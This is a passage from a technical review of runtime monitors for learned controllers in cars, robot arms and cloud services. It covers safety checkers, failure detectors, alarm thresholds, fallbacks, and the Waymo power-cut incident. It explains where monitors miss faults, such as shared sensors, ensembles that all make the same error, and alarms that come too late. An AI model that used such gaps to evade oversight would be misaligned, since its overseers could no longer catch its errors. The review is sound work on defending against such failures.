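Engineers can protect against a wrong model by assuming the worst about everything, but the monitor may then hardly ever let the learned controller drive. Nesti and colleagues kept their rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only about two metres wide.

The lidar check has the same problem. In a second experiment, Bansal and colleagues put the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, outside the car's path. The learned model drove past safely in all ten runs. With the earlier version of the check, which treated everything in view as a possible obstacle, the car completed only one run in ten because it kept making emergency stops.

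Letting the checker use the learned model's estimate of the lane markings improved this. The checker then braked fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane and released the accelerator for those in the next lane. The car completed seven runs in ten, averaging 15.1 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned model alone.

Safety standards normally forbid a checker from relying on an unverified output. Bansal and colleagues argue that the checker can rely on unverified lane estimates because a car with wrong lane estimates is unsafe anyway, and because lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection. They prove that the checker still catches every fault it caught before if the lane estimate is right.

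If the lane and obstacle estimates are both wrong, the new checker is riskier than the earlier one. Suppose a lane error causes a dangerous command half the time and misleads the checker half the time, and an undetected obstacle also causes a dangerous command half the time. When both errors occur, the car acts dangerously in 50% of cases with the earlier checker, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with none. How often this happens depends on how often the two errors coincide. The proof requires only that neither function uses the other's output, which is weaker than requiring that they fail independently. Both estimates come from the same learned model and sensor data, so low sun or an unusual road could make both wrong.

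A similar choice arises in traffic. When the car follows another at 15 m/s, a monitor that treats the car ahead as stationary requires a gap of 23.25 m. If the rule instead assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², a gap of 4.5 m is enough, because that car travels at least another 18.75 m before it stops. The second rule makes dense traffic possible, but the gap is too short if the car ahead hits a parked lorry and stops dead.

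### Tasks without a checkable definition of safety

The requirement to stop before an obstacle is easy to express as a calculation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex for systems that contain large general-purpose models, but notes that a monitor cannot check every property that engineers can verify in advance. Some properties depend on future behaviour or on physical conditions that no sensor measures, and others take too long to evaluate.

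In the cloud service, a monitor can check that a backup still exists or that a server has free memory. It is much harder to check that a new network setting will not inconvenience customers next week, or that a deleted log had no legal importance. For such effects, the monitor has to use a partial rule, which a harmful command can satisfy.

The idea of a recoverable region also assumes that a fallback can limit the damage later. This holds for a server restart or a change in capacity, which an operator can usually reverse, but not for deleting the only backup, because no later action can bring the data back. The monitor therefore has to recognise the danger of such a command before it runs.

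### When the monitor shares the controller's blind spot

If the learned model mistakes the trailer across the road for open sky and also supplies the monitor's obstacle distances, the stopping calculation will approve +2. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that a monitor uses, so engineers should not treat that description as fact.

Sharing a sensor has a similar effect even when the monitor contains no learned parts. In the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the neural network used three lidar distances to steer, and the monitor used the same three. If the lidar had reported a clear corridor in front of a wall, both would have been wrong. The researchers did not test this case.

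A monitor can compare what learned models detect from different sensors. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, one model detects objects in camera images and another in lidar data. The monitor compares their results only inside a zone around the vehicle, whose size and shape depend on speed, steering angle and braking distance. This avoids alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect. In a car park test, the researchers drove a Volkswagen ID.3 towards a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor reported the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

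The disagreement did not show which model was right, but stopping was safe in either case. The published evaluation is purely qualitative, with no rates of missed faults or false alarms, and the researchers had not yet tested the planned switch to perception without AI. The comparison also fails if both models miss the obstacle, because their object lists then match and the car drives on.

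## Can the model's own signals warn of a failure?

Comparing a camera with a lidar takes a second sensor and a second model. A cheaper approach is to look for signs of trouble in the controller itself, such as an unfamiliar input or a plan that keeps changing. Researchers have tested this mainly on robot arms that learned from human demonstrations, where a failed attempt usually has minor consequences.

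### Unfamiliar input

A controller is more likely to fail on inputs unlike those it learned from. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures this unfamiliarity with two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs, but only on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs nearly match on a familiar observation and differ on an unfamiliar one, so the difference between them serves as a score of how unfamiliar the observation is.

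In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to convert familiar observations into random noise centred on zero. An observation's score is the squared distance of the network's output from zero. If an ordinary image becomes (0.5, −1), it scores 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. An unfamiliar image might become (4, 3), which scores 25.

However, unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous. The example car may brake correctly for a purple lorry even if it has never encountered one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that even the best vision models make mistakes on familiar inputs too.

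### Uncertain and inconsistent actions

Many recent robot controllers generate their actions partly at random, so they can produce different actions for the same image. Widely scattered actions suggest uncertainty, but variance, the usual measure of scatter, is misleading when more than one action is right. If the car samples eight actions for the fallen branch, and four steer 10 degrees left and four steer 10 degrees right, the variance is large even though all eight are safe.

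Römer and colleagues therefore use entropy, sorting the samples into bins and measuring how evenly they are spread. Eight samples split equally between two bins have an entropy of 1 bit, while eight samples in eight different bins have 3 bits. A controller with two clear options therefore scores much lower than one with no clear option.

Engineers can also run an ensemble, a group of separately trained versions of the model, and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. A voter makes the same comparison but uses it to choose a command instead of to give a warning.

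Another sign of trouble is inconsistency over time. Robot controllers often plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that compares the overlapping parts. If the car plans to pass the branch on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, it may hit it. Sentinel compares sets of sampled plans, because two single samples can differ by chance. It then adds up the differences over the run.

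This check misses a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, such as placing an object in the wrong spot, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. Together, the two checks detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. Agia argues that erratic movement needs a fast response but a lack of progress does not. That is reasonable for a stalled robot arm, but a car accelerating steadily towards a trailer also moves consistently and needs to brake at once.

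### Classifiers that read activations

Engineers can use range limits on activations to look for values that hardware faults have corrupted. To look for subtler patterns that tend to accompany failure, they can record the controller's activations during successful and failed runs, then train a small network to distinguish the two kinds of run.

Most actions in a failed run are fine, but the label "failed" applies to the whole run. For example, a robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when putting it in the bowl. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by training on two comparisons. The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful one, and within a failed run, the average score should be higher after the score's sharpest rise than before it.

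They compared this classifier with other signals on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The table gives each signal's balanced accuracy on simulated household tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Random guessing scores 50%.

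| Signal | Tasks used to train the detector | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the model gives its own actions | 49–51% | 49–53% |
| Unfamiliar activations | 53–76% | 49–64% |
| Spread or inconsistency of sampled actions | 55–67% | 57–67% |
| Classifiers trained on activations | 67–85% | 69–83% |

Each range covers several methods. The model's confidence in its actions was practically useless as a warning. Classifiers did best, but they had the advantage of learning from failed runs, and the top one was the researchers' own. The unfamiliarity methods also received failed examples in this comparison, but the sampling methods did not.

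### Setting the alarm threshold

A detector needs a threshold to turn a score into an alarm. Most of these detectors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from successful runs.

Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs and sort the highest score from each in ascending order. With N runs and an allowed false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For α = 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th value.

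If a new successful run is of the same kind as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of an alarm is at most 5%.

A small calibration set limits how low a false-alarm rate the threshold can guarantee. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 19 calibration runs per task, so its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate was the highest of the 19 scores. With ten runs, the same rule cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 11.

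The guarantee limits false alarms on similar runs, but not missed failures. A detector that scored runs at random would satisfy it and still miss about 95% of the failures.

In practice, it matters that new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. Xu and colleagues calibrated detectors on a real robot under normal conditions, then changed the starting conditions, for example by crumpling the towel the robot had to fold. Most of the detectors got worse, and some raised an alarm on nearly every successful run.

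Scores also tend to rise and fall during a run, so many detectors use a threshold that changes over time. A proper conformal band sets this threshold high enough that 95% of successful runs stay below it from start to finish. If the threshold is instead set separately for each moment, so that 5% of successful runs exceed it at that moment, more than 5% of them will raise a false alarm, because each run has many chances to cross it. With 20 independent moments, 64% would.

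### Detectors that learn only from success

Xu and colleagues' detector, FAIL-Detect, needs no examples of failure. They tested it on four simulated tasks, including putting a square on a peg and passing a hammer from one robot arm to another. In some simulated runs, they raised the camera 10 cm partway through. They also tested it on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill.

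Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use the best of several scores in each setting, but a developer has to choose a score before knowing which will do best. The noise-based score was the most consistent.

Many of the warnings came too late to prevent the mistake. In the published examples, the alarm sounded as the square slipped from the gripper, as the arms dropped the hammer and as a fold failed. Xu and colleagues call the detection times practical because the alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended. That is a low standard, since an alarm can meet it after the mistake has already happened.

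FIPER, the detector by Römer and colleagues, combines two scores, one for how unfamiliar the input is and one for the entropy of the actions. They tested it on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. To cause failures, they changed conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. The table compares an alarm that goes off only when both scores cross their thresholds with one that goes off when either does.

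| Scores required | Type of threshold | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Band for the whole run | 72% | 16% |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Either | Band for the whole run | 98% | 82% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% |

The headline result of 91% comes with false alarms on about a third of successful runs, and it uses a type of threshold that doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms. Even with the two types that do, false alarms were more common than the 1% to 10% the researchers had set. One likely reason is that the test runs included altered scenes, while the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration.

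Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold catches nearly every failure, but with a constant threshold, it also interrupts more than half of the runs that would have succeeded. Römer and colleagues suggest this rule for settings where a failure could injure people or damage expensive equipment.

At the 91% setting, the alarm came on average after 30% of the maximum run length. The researchers did not measure when each failure began, so it is unclear whether the alarm came before the harmful action. If a robot dropped a block 20% of the way through, for example, an alarm at 30% would be too late to prevent it.

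Run length can also make a detector look better than it is. Some detectors, including Sentinel, add up scores over the whole run. Römer and colleagues found that these detectors catch failures largely because failed runs last longer. The total keeps growing as the run continues, and it crosses the threshold near the end.

### Warnings from vision-language-action models

Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to mark the start of each failure in the recorded videos. In four settings, their classifier's alarms came before the marked start on average, by 2% to 8% of the run's length, or 0.4 to 1.6 seconds if a run lasted 20 seconds. An older classifier, SAFE-MLP, was late on average in three of the four settings, and in one of them by 27% of the run's length.

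With an average lead this small, many alarms could have been late. But the harm can come after a failure starts. In one example, the score rose sharply when a book began to slip and peaked when the robot dropped it, so an alarm at the start of the slip could still leave time to react. The thresholds were also fairly sensitive, allowing false alarms on 15% to 25% of successful runs. On a real robot arm, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 91% to 97%.

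*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses changed conditions by training and calibrating a classifier partly on runs with added objects, different backgrounds or reworded instructions. The researchers compared it with SAFE, an earlier method that uses only the original conditions. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

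| Controller | Always raising an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every setting, but with π0 on the real robot it had a lower F1 score than an alarm that is always on. A constant alarm scores well on F1 when failures are common, and about 58% of those runs failed. Such an alarm would be useless in practice, but scoring below it means that the detector still missed many failures or raised many false alarms. The main results do not report when the alarms came, so they do not show whether a warning would have come before the harmful action.

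Acting on a warning is another way to test whether it comes early enough. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) trained a classifier on a small robot controller's activations from only the first 30% of each run. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a failing case above a successful one, was 0.764 in that period. When the classifier's score crossed a threshold, a larger controller took over.

The small controller alone failed in 646 of 700 simulated runs. Handing over to the larger controller on the classifier's warning rescued 10.1% of these runs, compared with 5.1% for handing over at random and 4.6% for a fixed schedule that used the larger controller as much. Some warnings therefore came early enough to prevent a failure, but about nine in ten failures still happened. Because the small controller rarely succeeded, the experiment is a weak test of how often a needless handover spoils a good run. Chen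 cites a study of language models in which interventions triggered by a much better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.94, lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points.

### A frozen camera in surgery

Huang and colleagues compared several signals on four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. Their tests used artificial tissue and simulated organs, and included 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. They caused 230 of the failures deliberately.

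Their own detector resembles a residual check. A neural network trained on successful demonstrations learned which camera image usually follows a given series of images and commands. The score measures how poorly the actual image fits what the network learned. The first three rows of the table use the camera on the robot's wrist.

| Signal | Failures detected | False alarms | Frozen camera detected (10 runs) |
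|---|---|---|---|
| Image does not fit the commands | 95.6% | 2.5% | 9 |
| Unfamiliar image, noise method | 61.9% | 2.5% | 1 |
| Unfamiliar image, two-network method | 42.2% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Disagreement among three controllers | 32.2% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 29.4% | 0% | 0 |

A frozen image looks familiar, and three controllers that receive it can easily agree on what to do. It becomes suspicious only when it stays the same after the robot has moved. The researchers' own detector caught only two of the ten frozen cameras when it did not receive the robot's commands as input. They note that a simple dedicated check may be enough for this fault.

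The average alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began, enough time for the controller on the real robot to choose about ten more actions. Delays ranged from 0.07 seconds for simulated blood on the lens to 3.44 seconds for an unusual starting position. Huang and colleagues counted a failure as detected only if the score crossed the threshold at or after the start of the failure, so this average could not have included advance warnings. With a fixed camera instead of the wrist camera, the same method detected only 46.2% of failures.

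### When every version agrees on the wrong answer

Disagreement within an ensemble is a poor warning of errors that its members share. Suppose three versions of the car's model output −6, −1 and +1 for a half-hidden cyclist. They disagree enough to set off the alarm. For the trailer at dusk, all three learned the same mistake and output +2.0, +2.1 and +1.9, so they disagree as little as they would on an empty road and the alarm stays off.

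Low disagreement between versions can mean that an input is very easy or that nearly every version fails on it. Eckhardt and Lee measure an input's difficulty by the share θ of versions that get it wrong. If there are two possible outputs, two randomly chosen versions disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ). This is 50% when half the versions are wrong and about 2% when either 1% or 99% are wrong.

Huang and colleagues did not isolate failures that all three controllers had learned, but their frozen camera had a similar effect because the controllers shared that input. Li and colleagues tested driving planners that often collided in the same scenarios, which is another reason for concern, although the planners' outputs may still have differed before the collisions.

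The other signals can also fail on the trailer. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence. If that happens here, the sampled actions may all lie close to +2 and successive plans may match. The unfamiliarity score may also stay low, because Römer and colleagues compute it from the controller's own compressed version of the image. If the trailer looks like open sky in that version, the input seems familiar.

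A classifier trained on failed runs has a better chance of warning of a failure, because the labels for which runs failed come from outside the controller. It still needs to have been trained on failures that produced similar activations. Park and colleagues' results on new tasks suggest that some failures do produce similar activations across tasks, perhaps because a robot goes through similar states when it drops a book and when it drops a tin. However, when a car accelerates smoothly towards a trailer, its controller's activations may resemble those on an open road, and the classifier could miss the failure.

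## Is there time to stop a wrong output, and what replaces it?

A warning prevents harm only if it comes early enough and something safer can take over from the controller. Many of the robot-arm alarms came too late. The time available and the choice of replacement both depend on the system.

### The time budget

Car engineers call the available time the fault-tolerant time interval. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) defines it as the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a failure if no safety mechanism acts. Detecting the fault and bringing the system under control must both happen within this interval.

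Suppose the example car is travelling at 20 m/s, with a trailer across the road 60 m ahead, when its model starts to output +2 instead of −6. If the brakes begin to act t seconds later and then slow the car at 6 m/s², it needs this many metres to stop:

20t + t² + (20 + 2t)² / 12

This reaches 60 m when t is 0.95 seconds, so that is the whole budget. With invented but plausible times, the car would spend it like this:

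| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a third suspicious output in a row | 0.20 s |
| The monitor's calculation | 0.03 s |
| Handing control to the fallback | 0.20 s |
| Brakes responding | 0.30 s |
| Total | 0.73 s |

The car stops in time. If the trailer is only 50 m away when the fault begins, the budget shrinks to 0.61 seconds, and the same sequence ends in a collision at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h).

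Some real systems allow less time. In the BMW system that Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, a working fallback must be active within 200 milliseconds of a failure. That is too short for some remedies that work well in a data centre. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) reports that a countermeasure that involved starting a new software container took up to 1.71 seconds in tests on a connected vehicle.

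Developers also have to plan for the slowest case. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that the longest delay measured in testing is not a proven upper limit, and that a full assessment must cover the sensors, communication links and machinery as well as the computer.

There is usually much more time to check a change to a server. If a disk has 60 gigabytes free and fills at 0.1 gigabytes per second, the controller has ten minutes to make room. A panel of language models could vote on its plan in a few seconds, a simulator could test the plan within a minute, and an engineer would still have time to read it. Once an irreversible command runs, such as deleting the only backup, it is too late for these checks.

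### Holding an output back or watching it run

A monitor can hold each output back until it passes a check, or it can run alongside the controller and intervene later. Holding outputs back stops a detected error before it has any effect, but it also delays every good output. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 0.6 m during each 30-millisecond check. A monitor that runs alongside the controller adds almost no delay, but the machinery may carry out several wrong commands before the monitor intervenes.

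*VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a monitor of the second kind for a robot arm that carries out ten actions per second. The monitor took about 27 milliseconds per action, but it ran while the arm was moving, so the controller waited only 0.008 milliseconds longer on average. No check missed its deadline in 500 steps, though that is only 50 seconds of operation. Correcting the movement took much longer than detecting the problem, because the model took 243 milliseconds to produce a new plan, longer than two actions.

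Many robot controllers plan several actions at once because of the planning delay. A longer plan keeps the robot moving while the model computes the next one, but it delays the response to a change in the scene, as *Physical AI* points out.

A system can use both arrangements. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) has a gate that checks a robot's task before it starts and a watcher that checks each step. In 99% of cases the gate took less than a millionth of a second, while robots typically have between 1 and 100 milliseconds per decision. Simple rules are therefore fast enough to apply to every output. Slower checks are harder to fit in, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time spent on diagnosis can lead to the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent.

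Whether a monitor must stop a wrong output before it takes effect or can intervene afterwards depends largely on how much damage one output can do. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second makes the car only 0.2 m/s faster, so a monitor can often intervene a little later. A single command can delete a backup, so the system has to hold that command back.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. If the controller makes ten decisions per second, the detector will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, or 360 times an hour.

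Almost none of the detector's alarms would be real. If one output in 100,000 is faulty, then 100,000 outputs (about 2 hours and 47 minutes of driving) contain one faulty output on average. Over that period, the detector raises an average of 0.95 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would hardly change this. The developer has to reduce the number of false alarms or make them less disruptive.

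One way to reduce them is to act only when several outputs in a row look suspicious. If the detector's mistakes are independent from one output to the next, the effect is large:

| Suspicious outputs required in a row | Average time between false alarms | Extra delay | Extra distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 0 s | 0 m |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| 3 | 28 hours | 0.2 s | 4 m |

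In practice, the mistakes are rarely independent. An unusual lorry that triggers the detector in one image will probably trigger it in the next. Suppose the detector still rejects 1% of good outputs, but each false rejection has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The car then gets three false rejections in a row about every two minutes instead of every 28 hours.

Requiring persistence also makes the detector miss faults that last for only one output. This matters less for the car, because the output from the next image usually corrects a brief error, but it makes the method useless for a single irreversible command.

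A monitor can smooth its score instead of counting alarms. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) does this in a mobile network, where software tests proposed changes on a simulation of the network and tracks how far the simulation's predictions differ from later measurements. At each step, the new score is β times the old score plus (1 − β) times the latest mismatch. If the score starts at zero and the mismatch then stays at m, the score after t steps is m(1 − βᵗ).

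If the mismatch is twice the alarm threshold, the score crosses the threshold after four steps with β = 0.8 and after seven with β = 0.9. A mismatch four times the threshold takes only three steps with β = 0.9, so smoothing delays the response to large errors less. In the example car with the trailer at 60 m, the budget allows four steps but not seven.

False alarms are disruptive even at rates that sound low. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that, in simulated drives without faults, a monitor that looked four steps ahead rejected 8% of good commands and switched to its fallback an average of 1.5 times per drive. Looking only one step ahead cut the false rejections to 1%, but the monitor then reacted too late in drives with faults.

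### Four kinds of replacement

**Repeating the last good plan** is the fastest option because the plan already exists. If the car's last accepted plan covered the next two seconds, the car can follow it while the model recovers. The plan becomes less reliable with every step because it doesn't reflect anything that has happened since it was made. The mobile network's software can similarly fall back on the past action that produced the best measured result. Choosing that action requires no prediction, but the action may not suit the current traffic.

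**Switching to a simpler controller**, as in the Simplex architecture, provides a response to the current situation, but the simpler controller can have its own weaknesses. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) tested switching in a simulated car whose learned controller responded late. With an average delay of 0.3 seconds, switching to secondary controllers made the car much less likely to get dangerously close to the vehicle ahead, but increased the sideways risk. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) found that a cruise control system's emergency fallback could violate the safety constraint it was meant to protect.

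**Stopping** works if the system has a safe state, which *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) defines as one that guarantees safety once the system reaches it. A robot arm can often hold still. A car can stop at the roadside, but it is still in danger if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. An aircraft in flight has no such state, because its wings produce lift only while it moves through the air, so its fallback may have to work for hours over an ocean.

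Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a failure by going to a safe state, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. One vehicle can contain both kinds of system. The BMW system has two sets of steering and brakes, because the car needs them even to stop, but only one drive unit, because losing engine power is safe enough.

**Asking a person** brings in judgement that the other fallbacks lack, but it is slow. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car at 20 m/s travels 200 m before receiving it, so the car needs another fallback to keep it safe while it waits.

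### Arbitration graphs

Designers can arrange several fallbacks in order, so that a fault does not lead straight to an emergency stop. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) does this with an arbitration graph, a ranked set of behaviours such as "follow lane" and "change lane left". The software gets a plan from the highest-ranked suitable behaviour and checks it before the car carries it out. If the plan fails the check, the software tries the next behaviour.

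Every behaviour has to supply two plans, the one it intends to follow and a fail-safe plan for getting out of trouble. The check passes only if the fail-safe plan avoids a collision under worst-case assumptions about where other vehicles might go. If no normal behaviour passes, the car works down this list:

1. It continues the last manoeuvre, if that plan still passes the check.
2. It carries out the fail-safe plan.
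3. It makes an emergency stop.

The emergency stop is the only command that does not have to pass the check. If it did, a fault in the checker or a situation with no good options could leave the car without any command. Spieker and colleagues therefore require the stop to be simple and to work without any knowledge of the surroundings.

In one simulated test, the researchers deliberately made the lane-change behaviour too optimistic and had another car approach fast in the target lane. Without the check, the controlled car began to change lanes after 1.9 seconds and collided at 5.3 seconds. With the check, it stayed in its lane, slowed down and let the other car pass. The test shows how the design works, but the researchers wrote the scenario by hand, and the result gives little indication of how often the check would fail in real traffic.

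### The Safety Shell

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that monitors a car's driving plans as they run and tries to intervene as late as is safe. The car has two or more channels, each a complete driving system with its own model of the surroundings and its own planner. Every 0.1 seconds, a program called the arbiter checks each channel's plan against every channel's model.

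For each plan, the arbiter calculates the last safe intervention time. This is how much longer the car could follow the plan and still avoid an unacceptable risk by braking hard. The arbiter then applies three rules, with these settings in the published simulations:

- It uses the preferred channel if that channel's plan leaves at least 1.9 seconds.
- If the current plan leaves less, it considers switching to a channel with a safe plan. It considers the second channel once 1.5 seconds remain and the third once 1.0 second remains.
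- If only 0.4 seconds remain and no channel has a safe plan, it brakes hard.

The waiting times are calculated from what counts as comfortable braking. At 20 m/s, a car needs 57 m to stop if it brakes at 3.5 m/s², but only 25 m at 8 m/s². At that speed, it covers the 32 m difference in 1.6 seconds. A channel meant to brake gently therefore has to take over about 1.6 seconds before the last moment for emergency braking.

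In one test, the first channel placed a pedestrian far from the road, while the second correctly detected that the pedestrian was about to cross. With 1.6 seconds left, the arbiter kept the first channel in case it corrected itself. A tenth of a second later, the arbiter switched to the second channel, and the car continued without emergency braking.

The researchers compared this design with a conventional monitor that has its own model of the surroundings but can only trigger an emergency stop.

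| Simulated fault | Result | Emergency-stop monitor | Safety Shell, two channels | Safety Shell, three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel misses an object | Collisions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Journeys completed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| First two channels miss the same object | Collisions | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Journeys completed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Second channel detects a pedestrian who is not there | Journeys completed | 0% | 100% | 100% |

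The last row shows how a better fallback makes false alarms less disruptive. The conventional monitor braked at 8 m/s² for the non-existent pedestrian, while the Safety Shell braked at only 0.2 m/s².

The third channel prevented the collisions because the researchers had left it free of the fault. A real third channel might well miss the same object, and Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method to measure how much the channels' unknown weaknesses overlap. They also expect trouble in crowded scenes, where the channels may reject each other's plans until the car cannot move.

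### When every car needs the same fallback

Schmid and colleagues assume that BMW's fallback works independently of the failure that triggers it. This assumption is harder to defend when many vehicles share one fallback, as a power cut in San Francisco showed.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. The taxis passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the outage caused a surge in requests, and some taxis had to wait for an answer.

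Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. The first hours went well. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual number, and some cars stood at dark intersections until someone replied. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

According to the filing, there were 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some had other causes, such as congestion, and more than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport agency, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

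Asking for help was a reasonable fallback for one uncertain car. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. With invented rates, if 829 cars each need 30 seconds of help per hour at random times, they keep about seven assistants busy. If the power cut makes each car ask for 30 seconds of help every two minutes, they need about 207 assistants. A fallback with ten times the capacity it normally needs can therefore still fail when one event makes all the cars use it.

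Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo had started returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the taxis were blocking others, so assistants may have had to free them in a particular order. He also notes that the cars could not have received remote help if the power cut had disabled wireless communications. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

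Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark lights and a way to mark an area as having a power cut. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in a marked area can cross dark intersections without asking the assistants (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This reduces the assistants' load, but it also gives the cars a new shared input through which a wrong message could affect all of them at once.

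The change addresses only power cuts. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio district. Some ran out of battery power and had to be towed, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

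## How much reliability can be claimed for a controller with its checks?

Before the finished car has driven very far, a car maker has to estimate how often its controller and all the surrounding checks will fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over on request. BMW measured the parts separately and calculated the risk of the whole, because a large fleet would have to drive for many years to show, by counting failures, that a reasonably safe car is safe. The paper calls this problem the "approval trap".

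### Three sensors and a thousand pedestrians

In the framework's invented example, a camera, a lidar and a radar look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one in time. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times.

It would be rash to conclude that the first sensor never fails. The framework therefore estimates each failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which follows from treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, or about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with probability

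p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

which is about once in 91,000 encounters. A developer who tested the sensors and the voter as one sealed unit would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. The calculation therefore needs only about a hundredth of the test data. Mobileye's plan to validate its two channels separately depends on similar reasoning.

### Adding one shared cause

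Now suppose that once in 10,000 encounters, a fault in the clock that synchronises the sensors makes all three miss the pedestrian. The vote then fails with probability

10⁻⁴ + (1 − 10⁻⁴) × 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

This is ten times the earlier figure, and the clock causes 90% of the failures. Making every sensor ten times more reliable would reduce the total only from 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.00 × 10⁻⁴.

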